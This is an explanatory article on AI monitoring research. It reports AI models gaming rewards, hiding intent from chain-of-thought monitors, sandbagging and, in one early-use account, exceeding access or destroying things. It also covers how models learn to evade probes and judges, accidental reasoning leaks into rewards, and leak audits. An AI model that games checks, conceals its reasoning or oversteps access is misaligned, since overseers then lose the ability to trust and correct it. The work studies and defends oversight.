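Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* applied this design to hallucinations, false claims presented as fact. Goodfire collected answers from Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had a larger model with web search label the claims, and trained probes on the labels. During reinforcement learning, some probes flagged doubtful claims, and the policy wrote a correction or retraction for each. Other probes graded these responses to supply the reward. After about 360 updates, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. The run cost about $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five updates with the larger model as the judge.

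Most of the improvement depended on running the probes while the model answered. The inserted corrections themselves accounted for 12.5 percentage points, and their effect on the rest of each answer accounted for another 35. Only about 10 points came from the policy making fewer false claims.

Most importantly for monitoring, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained policy's own activations. By contrast, the probe that Wong and colleagues used as a penalty read the activations of the coding model being trained, and the probe's scores drifted. This suggests that reading the original model protects a probe, but the tasks also differed in how much the policy could gain from evasion. The coding model could earn full reward by cheating undetected, while nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured hallucination for its own sake.

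Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that naive backpropagation through a probe teaches the model to fool it, while the frozen-copy design remained effective over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that using interpretability in training could make it unreliable as an independent check, and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This works only if training with the first set doesn't also weaken the second.

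Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, arrives at a similar condition in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Byrnes thinks Mowshowitz's rule is right for language models but sees an exception for a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes believes the brain does. A probe could read the beliefs and contribute to a reward that updates only the desires, so the reward would never directly change what the probe reads.

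Byrnes later added the correction that if such a system happens to find a way of deceiving that doesn't trigger the probe, the reward will reinforce it, though the reward can't directly create it. This can happen quickly, as it did in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues. Language models also have no known boundary between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggests restricting the probe's influence to the weights responsible for desires, but adds that such weights may not exist.

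### Whether black-box pressure spreads to other probes

The comments on Nanda's post also include a disagreement about whether it is safer to train on only a probe's score, without backpropagating through the probe. Nanda is less worried about this method but accepts that it could still break the probe. A commenter expects it to be worse, arguing that backpropagation will probably teach the model little beyond how to defeat that particular probe. Without the gradient, the commenter argues, training has to find a change in the model's thinking that stops the probe from firing, and such a change should fool other probes too.

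One reply is that a reward model is much like a probe, because it applies a linear layer to a language model's final activations, and that using reward models doesn't seem to have seriously harmed interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network from the policy, so training on one is closer to using an original-model probe than a probe on the policy's own activations.

Later experiments by Wong and colleagues settle part of this. A penalty based only on a probe's score damaged the probe, so keeping a probe out of the gradient is not enough to protect it. Scores at layers far from the penalised one hardly fell, which is evidence against the commenter's view. In the runs with judges, however, the withheld judges also lost accuracy, which supports that view.

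Black-box pressure may therefore spread mainly through what the model writes, and less through how it represents a given text. This is a guess based on runs that used different kinds of monitor. Settling the dispute would require training the same model on the same task both ways, then testing both versions with varied probes that neither run had used.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

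Training can also reward a model for reasoning that a monitor can use. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested this in three environments with known loopholes. In the first, a model writes short Python programs and can pass two visible tests without solving the general problem. A hidden test checks for a general solution. In the second, the model solves hard mathematics problems, and the scoring accepts any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third, it translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earns reward for anything that compiles, including translations that lose the original meaning.

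The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the monitor was another Qwen model of the same size that read only the prompt and the chain of thought. The table shows averages from the end of training. Its last column, calculated from the hacking rate, shows the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Environment | Reward | Answers that hack | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
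|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only (monitor withheld) | 96% | 92% | 4% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Python | Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Mathematics | Task only (monitor withheld) | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | Task only (monitor withheld) | 85% | 16% | 15% |
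| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 26% | 51% | 74% |

The first two rows for each environment compare a withheld monitor with the same monitor in the reward. When most answers are hacks, a monitor's accuracy puts tight limits on its recall. In the Python runs, recall was at least 92% with the monitor withheld and at most 40% with it in the reward. In mathematics, it was about 32% with the monitor withheld and between 3% and 7% with it in the reward. In Lean, it was at most 19% with the monitor withheld and below 1% with it in the reward.

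Withholding the monitor was better every time, but it left a useful monitor only in the Python runs. Anwar and colleagues conclude that reasoning can become misleading without any pressure from a monitor. In the mathematics runs, the model learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then submit a negative number. This hack does not require written planning, and the system prompt had already hinted that negative answers earn more. Accuracy also fell during these runs, but that may only reflect the spread of hacking.

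The third reward in the table favours answers that are predictable from the reasoning that came before them. For each problem, the policy writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an answer. With z for one chain of thought and o for its answer, the extra reward is based on

ln π(o | z) − ln (average of π(o | z′) over all 16 chains of thought z′)

Suppose one answer overwrites the tests. If the model says in the chain of thought before that answer that it will overwrite them, the answer might have a probability of 0.5 after that chain of thought and 0.01 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.04, and the expression comes to 2.5. If all 16 chains of thought look like honest work, and the answer has a probability of 0.05 after each, the expression is zero. The calculation requires no labels for misconduct and no judgement from the monitor.

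Adding this term greatly reduced hacking in all three environments, but how much it improved detection is less clear. The monitor's accuracy of 89% in Python and 94% in mathematics is at best barely better than never flagging anything, so those figures mostly reflect how rare hacking had become. Other evidence is more encouraging. A different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with training on the task and monitor alone, adding the term raised the score from 1.7 to 2.6 in Python and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, but barely changed it in mathematics. In separate Python runs with a smaller model and no monitor in the reward, the term generally reduced missed hacks but increased false alarms.

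The extra term lowers performance. The Python model solved 71% of problems, compared with 78% for a model trained on the hidden test as well, and 23% of the Lean model's translations were correct, compared with 34%. With a better monitor, the extra term was sometimes unnecessary. When Anwar and colleagues used a Llama monitor whose prompt described the mathematics loophole, the model stayed honest under the monitor's reward alone in two of three runs and learned to evade the monitor in the third.

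The reward also uses the policy's own probabilities, so in theory a private code that only the policy understands scores as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues looked for such codes by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations correctly while its monitor predicted a wrong answer. Without the extra reward term, the model left out steps and fooled the monitor almost every time. With it, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs. In three others it partly succeeded, sometimes by putting mistakes in its reasoning and ignoring them when it answered. In the fifth, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, but it also failed at the equations. Calculating the reward with another model's probabilities should discourage private codes, though Anwar and colleagues haven't tested this.

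Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, used different models for training and evaluation. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one addition, such as a suggested answer, a relevant fact, or pressure to deceive or to fail on purpose. They aimed to train the model to state in its reasoning when the addition had influenced it. In their reinforcement-learning method, a large Qwen3.5 model judged the answer and the reasoning separately. The trained model gained 4 points if its answer followed the addition and its reasoning said so, lost 2 if only one of these was true, and got nothing if neither was. Two other methods trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had extra instructions to explain the addition's role.

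A monitor's success is hard to measure because the model might have given the suggested answer without the suggestion. Suppose it gives that answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 20% without. The suggestion then caused at least three quarters of the suggested answers. If a monitor flags 60% of all the suggested answers, its recall on those that the suggestion caused could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. Fu and colleagues calculated two scores by multiplying each end of the range by the share of unaffected cases that the monitor did not flag.

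They tested three policies with three monitors that had played no part in training: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The higher score improved in all 27 combinations of policy, method and monitor, and the lower one improved in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100. Two of the monitors came from different companies than the judge used in reinforcement learning, so the policies had probably not just learned to satisfy that judge.

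A model can become easier to monitor without behaving better. A model earns this reward for deceiving someone as long as it admits the deception in its reasoning, and earns nothing for ignoring the pressure. In one example, the model has to market an app that secretly collects data, and its answer promotes the app's privacy both before and after training. Before training, two of the three monitors never detected the influence of the sales pressure in four attempts. After training, all three detected it every time. Fu and colleagues also didn't test models that were trying to hide something, which is when a monitor matters most.

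### Choosing for each monitor

A reasonable default for the coding team is to train on the tests and a judge of finished code, and hold back the chain-of-thought monitor and at least one probe. A held-out monitor should take a different kind of input from the one in the reward, because similar judges can lose accuracy together. The judge of finished code must also never see the reasoning, or it will grade that too.

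Replacing a damaged monitor is difficult because it requires examples of the trained model's own misconduct, labelled by something other than the damaged monitor. The replacement can work only if what it reads still contains evidence of the misconduct. Several entries in the table are judgements because few experiments have tested whether a new monitor can be built after training on an old one.

| Monitor used in training | What training on it gains | What it puts at risk | Independent monitor that remains | Could a developer build a fresh one? |
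|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of finished answers | Less of the misconduct it can recognise | Its own recall and that of similar judges | Chain-of-thought monitor and probes, subject to spillover | Yes, if the new judge is stronger or has extra information, such as hidden tests |
| Chain-of-thought monitor, as a penalty | Often an early fall in misconduct | The open statements of intent that make it useful | Probes and hidden tests | Doubtful, because the reasoning may no longer contain the evidence |
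| Reward for informative or candid reasoning | Reasoning that reveals more | Some task performance, and plain language if a private code develops | Probes, and a chain-of-thought monitor built on a different model | Probably, while the reasoning stays in plain language |
| Fixed probe on the policy, with backpropagation | Direct pressure on how the model represents misconduct | That probe, and perhaps similar ones | Chain-of-thought monitor | Possibly, from directions that the old probe didn't read |
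| Fixed probe on the policy, score only | Less of the misconduct it already detects | Its recall, through drift and through new kinds of misconduct | Chain-of-thought monitor, and perhaps probes at distant layers | Plausible but unproven |
| Refreshed probe on the policy | A monitor that is harder to evade during the run | Possibly the ability to probe for that behaviour at all | Chain-of-thought monitor and hidden tests | Least likely of all the probes |
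| Original-model probe, score only | A cheap reward for qualities that are expensive to check | Recall on text that the original model misjudges | Chain-of-thought monitor, and probes on the trained policy | Likely, and in Goodfire's runs the old probes still worked |

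## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the monitors that read their models' chains of thought out of the training reward. OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on the reasoning, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its published description of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still avoided training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Both companies have since found that some of their graders could see the reasoning anyway.

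### How reasoning reaches a reward by mistake

A large reinforcement-learning run uses many training environments, each containing problems, tools for the model, and code that calculates the reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer as one stream of text with markers between them, so the reward code has to remove the reasoning before scoring the rest.

In the coding run, a team might add a judge of code quality and send it the whole transcript instead of just the finished program. If the model writes in its chain of thought that redefining run_tests() would be quicker than solving the problem, the judge sees this and gives a low score. The update then makes the model less likely to write that remark, even though nobody asked the judge to monitor the reasoning, and the model may keep overwriting run_tests() without mentioning it.

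This kind of mistake is easy to miss because the reward still rises and the model still improves. A judge that sees more of the transcript may even give more sensible scores. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that no one was responsible for checking them all.

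### Anthropic's leaks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed the largest known leak. A technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected environments for office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

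Redwood lists two previous cases. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 to its training signal, apparently because the company hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of the run.

The problem continued after Mythos Preview. In August, Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) covering newer models. According to a summary by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to reduce this to below 0.1%.

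Anthropic doesn't know how much the 8% leak changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This is good evidence that the model wasn't using a private code, at least in mathematics. But the test would miss a simpler kind of damage, in which a model learns to leave "let's hack" out of its reasoning. The rest would still be in plain English, so a paraphrase of it would work equally well.

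Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a secret side task to complete without a monitor noticing. Where the model wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. The leak and the model's general ability, which had grown more than between earlier releases, may both have contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects only by training a copy of the model without the error.

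Anthropic discusses the leak as part of a wider risk it calls "Goodharting", in which a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so the result no longer reflects its behaviour elsewhere. Developers can cause this by training directly on the evaluation or by repeatedly adjusting the training until the evaluation improves. Supervising the chain of thought can also affect evaluations that look different from the training tasks.

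To limit this, Anthropic follows the machine-learning practice of splitting data into training, validation and test sets. Its training monitors, audits and deployment monitors serve as the test set, and their scores never enter a reward. When one of them reveals a problem, the developers build a small fixed evaluation that recreates it and test fixes on that evaluation. The final training data come from a third source.

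Mythos Preview went through a version of this process. During early use inside Anthropic, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic added environments that penalised such behaviour, without copying the settings where staff had seen it. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, so a more covert version of the behaviour earned nothing extra. In the worked example of the coding model, by contrast, the unflagged hack took over because it still earned the full task reward.

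Anthropic hasn't strictly withheld these monitors from training, since their findings lead to changes in it. But the monitors pass on much less information than a score in the reward would, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that the amount matters. The researchers took transcripts of reward hacks that the training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. The model brought none of them below the threshold for a severe issue with one attempt at each, but succeeded with about 40% when it could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Because the model was rewriting finished transcripts and its weights didn't change, the experiment doesn't show how fast training would produce the same evasions.

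Redwood's main complaint is that the small error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to change its procedures before a larger one could reach Mythos Preview. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check on new environments in a couple of weeks. Redwood also worries that if Mythos Preview does something harmful and its reasoning contains no sign of intent, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the harm was an accident or training taught the model not to write the intent down.

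Redwood concedes that Anthropic's conclusions about risk didn't depend much on reading the chain of thought. Anthropic had written that doing so isn't a reliable way to detect attempted harm in general. The leak therefore damaged a possible source of evidence more than it damaged the safety argument Anthropic had made.

### OpenAI's leak and the limits of its tests

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seeming to have kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed leaks of its own, which it had found by scanning past runs with an automatic detector it had built. Some of the language models that graded transcripts had been able to read the chain of thought. The affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Instant was also trained with such a grader.

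OpenAI concluded in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that the leak probably hadn't done substantial damage. Redwood Research, which saw an early draft, describes and assesses the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

OpenAI first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. A monitorability score from OpenAI's previously published evaluations also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI then reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. Finally, it deliberately trained models with graders that read the reasoning. Various amounts of this training didn't change the properties of the reasoning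 that OpenAI measured, and all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

Redwood found this fairly convincing. It mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that its concern about deploying the models had fallen by 80%. The remaining doubt is whether the tests were sensitive enough. If two graders with slightly different prompts disagree on 3% of episodes, comparing them can't show that access to the reasoning changes the verdict on another 1%.

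Even an effect of 1% could matter because frontier training runs are very large. Redwood guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, and assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength, as the policy gradient implies for small steps. One percent of 1.5% of ten trillion tokens is 1.5 billion, so the undetectable part of the leak could have had the same effect as training on 1.5 billion tokens in which the reasoning fully determined the grade. Redwood suspects that this is more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used.

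Pressure can also be strong on one kind of remark while having almost no effect on the average grade. Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader marked it down only in those. That would be 15 episodes in a million across the whole run (the review gives 150, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 in a million). The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The comparison of graders would not reveal this, and the monitorability score would stay level because none of its evaluations test for that remark.

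A chain-of-thought monitor might still catch such a model when it tried to do something harmful, because the model would have to reason about the action to plan it. But developers would lose evidence about what the model wants. Redwood puts the chance that the leak suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they also thought the imagined case unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't settle the question, because they measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and different habits may change at different speeds.

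### Whether monitorability has held up

The score that OpenAI relied on comes from *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change one thing in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model followed. In a third group, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model hacked the reward in a coding task.

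The score, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI tracked the monitorability score through two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. The score rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards, and OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at current scale doesn't materially degrade monitorability. It cautioned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might differ. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Scores were generally good, but the exceptions included a sycophancy test called Scruples, where monitorability was very low.

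One evaluation, which tested for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), did seem to get worse late in a run. The researchers ran each problem 30 times with a change to the prompt and 30 times without it, and attributed any increase in the measured behaviour to the change. If the model gave 6 wrong answers without the change and 8 with it, chance could easily explain the difference, but the original method would treat two of the eight as sandbagging. A monitor that found no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning would then appear to have missed it.

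Guan and colleagues traced the apparent decline to cases like these. As training went on, the change to the prompt affected the model less, so noise made up more of the measured effect. Their corrected method uses 18 of the 30 samples on each side to check that the effect is real (larger than 1.96 standard errors) and calculates the score from the other 12. Using the same samples for both steps would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect. After about step 600, fewer than a tenth of the problems passed, too few for OpenAI to report a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it also leaves no measure of how monitorable sandbagging was later in that run.

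These results are encouraging for frontier training, but they don't show that withholding the monitor was responsible. Testing this would require a second run for comparison, in which the monitor's verdicts entered the reward. Anwar and colleagues made this comparison with small models, and the withheld monitor did better each time.

More recent findings are less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2026, examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains, which is called controllability. A model that scores high on either has more room to misbehave without leaving a trace in its reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, but together they indicate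 that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Reinforcement learning has had conflicting effects on controllability. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) introduced the controllability measure in March, with tasks such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such restrictions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. Larger models had more control, but more reinforcement learning reduced it. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. The models or the training methods may have differed, and a developer shouldn't count on reinforcement learning to either increase or reduce control.

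Better pretraining also leaves a monitor with less to read. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and lower perplexity means it predicts better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes to their architecture. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. If the coding model can work out how to overwrite run_tests() without writing anything down, its written reasoning may contain no plan for a monitor to find, even if no reward has ever affected that reasoning.

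The UK's AI Security Institute has watched for such changes while testing frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A developer can recover some monitorability by choosing a smaller model and having it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It also needed more computation to answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also made it easier to monitor. Most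 of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about these questions, because it revealed less in its replies.

### Pressure without a leak

Even when no grader can see the reasoning, feedback spillover from the outputs can still change it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, suspects that this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidental leaks did. Anthropic's models seem to Greenblatt to write significantly less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt's explanation is that Anthropic's models don't strongly distinguish the thinking field from the output, and sometimes think in the output.

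Suppose the coding model works out part of its plan in the visible answer. A judge of finished answers is meant to read that part, and it gives a lower score if the plan mentions overwriting the tests. If the model treats its private reasoning as the same kind of text, it learns to leave such remarks out of both. This can happen without a bug in any environment, so inspecting the reward code would not reveal the problem.

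Greenblatt presents this as a current guess, and no experiment has isolated the effect. Greenblatt also expects this pressure mainly to change what a model tends to write down, with less effect on its ability to do tasks without written reasoning. A monitor would then keep most of its value on tasks so hard that the model has to reason in writing. It would lose more on simple decisions that take very little thought, such as overwriting a test function.

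Optimization pressure on one model's reasoning can also affect later models trained on its outputs. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that earlier Claude models had written. Those models had learned from still older ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect incentive it knows of on Mythos Preview's reasoning. Anthropic also applied filters that could read the chain of thought to some of the transcripts, which put selection pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI also trains some of its models on earlier models' outputs, so a habit caused by a leak could persist in later models.

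In its review of OpenAI's report, Redwood considers it very plausible that spillover and inheritance matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on direct training on the chain of thought. Leaks can still do harm, but they are much easier to find and fix than spillover or inheritance.

### Auditing a run for leaks

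The audit below builds on suggestions from Redwood, and a small team could carry it out.

1. Draw a random sample of episodes from the run and save the exact input that each reward function, reward model or judge received. Give the sample to someone who knows that the reasoning should not be in it.
2. Take some of the same episodes and change only the reasoning. Replace it with unrelated text, then with an open admission of cheating, and recalculate the reward each time. Also recalculate it with nothing changed, to measure how much the grader varies by itself.
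3. Repeat both checks in every environment, and again whenever a team changes its reward code.
4. Take extra samples from the end of training, where a small leak may have a large influence on the final model.

In the first step, if a leak affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes include none of the affected ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the known leaks and to Anthropic's new target.

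| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (minimum estimate) | 2.7% | 6% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | about 200 |
| Anthropic's target for new controls | 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 (maximum) | 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

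One person reading 100 inputs would almost certainly have found the 8% leak, but would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smallest one. Finding no leaks in 100 inputs rules out only leaks above roughly 3%, with 95% confidence, so it wouldn't have ruled out the one in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Confirming that a leak is below 0.1% takes thousands of inputs, so a developer would need a program to do most of the reading. The program could search every input for passages copied from the reasoning, but it might miss a summary or a paraphrase.

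Checking each environment separately makes you much more likely to find a leak. An environment that supplies 0.01% of all episodes will rarely appear in a random sample of the whole run, but if its code always passes the reasoning to the grader, one episode from that environment is enough to reveal the leak. If the code does so only occasionally, such as when it cuts an overlong answer in the wrong place, finding the leak takes more samples, including some designed to trigger the error.

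The second step can find leaks that a reader overlooks, such as a score that another program has already calculated from the reasoning, but it is worse at finding weak effects. Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten, and its marks for the same input have a standard deviation of one point. If seeing the reasoning lowers the mark by one point in one episode in a hundred, the average change is 0.01 points. The difference between two marks has a standard deviation of √2, so the average difference over n pairs has a standard error of √2/√n. It takes about 80,000 pairs for the change to reach two standard errors. An open admission of cheating should change the mark much more than ordinary reasoning does, so it is worth inserting one. Reading the input avoids the problem because it shows whether the reasoning was there, however little it affected the mark.

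If the audit finds a leak after training, the model's reasoning may already have changed. Retraining without the leak is the cleanest remedy but also the most expensive. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a cheaper option, an extra stage of training with no monitor and a reward for informative reasoning like the one Anwar and colleagues tested. They tried it on models that had become harder to monitor through compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three cases. However, the reward depends on the link between reasoning and output, so it may not bring back remarks about a goal that had no effect on the answer, the kind Redwood was most concerned about losing.

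## Using a held-back monitor to accept or reject trained models

Suppose the coding team keeps its chain-of-thought monitor out of the reward throughout training. Afterward, the team gives the model a set of test problems, runs the monitor on its reasoning, and releases the model only if the monitor flags few enough answers. This check still creates selection pressure, though it passes on far less information than a penalty on every flagged answer would.

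### Rejecting models and training them to pass

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that rejecting models that fail a test is fundamentally different from training models to pass it. The essay responds to the view that a developer who detects misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) can only pause AI development or train against the detector.

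MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, most of them bad. A run based on a random idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Any misaligned model that fails the test would pass after a small change to its weights.

If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects about 10% of the models that pass to be aligned, the same share as before, because training would mostly turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. This is an intuition about how training behaves, and MacDermott doesn't present it as a proof.

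Now suppose the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails, and starts again with another random idea. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of those also pass. Half of the 18 passing models are aligned. Since 18% of runs pass, the developer needs an average of about 5.6 runs (1/0.18) to get a model that passes.

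MacDermott compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but only Bob's candidates can prepare for it.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

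odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

The odds start at 1 to 9, and the test multiplies them by 9, which makes them 1 to 1. If every model learns to pass during training, the ratio of pass rates falls to 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

Using a monitor to reject models makes it less useful for monitoring after release. Any misaligned model that passes is one the monitor failed to detect, so running the same monitor again will probably miss it too. The developer needs a different monitor for the released model.

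### What the 50% depends on

MacDermott's result requires each model to be a fresh draw from an unchanged distribution. The outcome of one attempt must give no information about the next attempt's chances, and the test results must not affect how the developer trains. The result also depends on how common aligned models are and how good the test is.

| Situation | Runs that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs needed |
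|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott's example | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Alignment is rarer | 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
| Alignment is rarer and the test is weaker | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |
| A second test with independent errors | 10% | 81% | 1% | 90% | 11.1 |
| A second test that shares half the blind spot | 10% | 81% | 5% | 64% | 7.9 |
| A second test with the same blind spot | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
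| Developers learn from past scores | 10% | 90% | 50% | 17% | 1.9 |

MacDermott accepts that selection is "still pretty doomed" if only 1% of trained models are aligned and the test is only twice as likely to pass an aligned model as a misaligned one. Adding tests helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. Similar judges can lose accuracy together, so a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor are a more promising pair than two prompted judges.

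The last row shows the most dangerous case because it looks like progress. Suppose the developers study the scores of rejected models and keep whatever changes raise them, until half of all misaligned models pass. The overall pass rate rises from 18% to 54%, and a passing model now has only a 17% chance of being aligned. The pass rate would also reach 54% if the changes had instead raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 55% without changing the test's accuracy, but then a passing model would have a 92% chance of being aligned. The developers can't distinguish these two cases from the gate's results alone.

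### When all the attempts share a flaw

A commenter on MacDermott's essay objects that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. Alignment might be fairly easy, so that many of the ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. The ideas also come from one community of researchers, and sometimes from the same person, so each failure should make the developer less confident in the rest.

The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half of all training runs produce an aligned model, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. The average success rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually release one, even if alignment is hard and every passing model is misaligned. If alignment is easy, 90% of passing models are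 aligned, so the overall chance that the released model is aligned is 20% of 90%, or 18%.

Each failure makes the hard case more likely, so if five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being aligned. If a developer decides in advance to stop after two attempts, any model it releases has a 45% chance of being aligned, but it often releases nothing.

MacDermott's method therefore works best when some of the ideas would work and others wouldn't, and when the developer is willing to give up.

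### The case for training on the test

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott that training on a test can change how many models are aligned as well as the quality of the test, and that the product of the two is what matters.

In MacDermott's example, rejecting models that fail the test multiplies the odds that an accepted model is aligned by 9. If training on the test made it worthless, training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to beat rejection. If training only weakened the test, so that 30% of misaligned models passed instead of 10%, the test would still multiply the odds by 3, and the share would need to rise only to 25% to break even. Training on the test would also require fewer runs, which matters if the developer can't afford to discard several runs that each cost billions of dollars.

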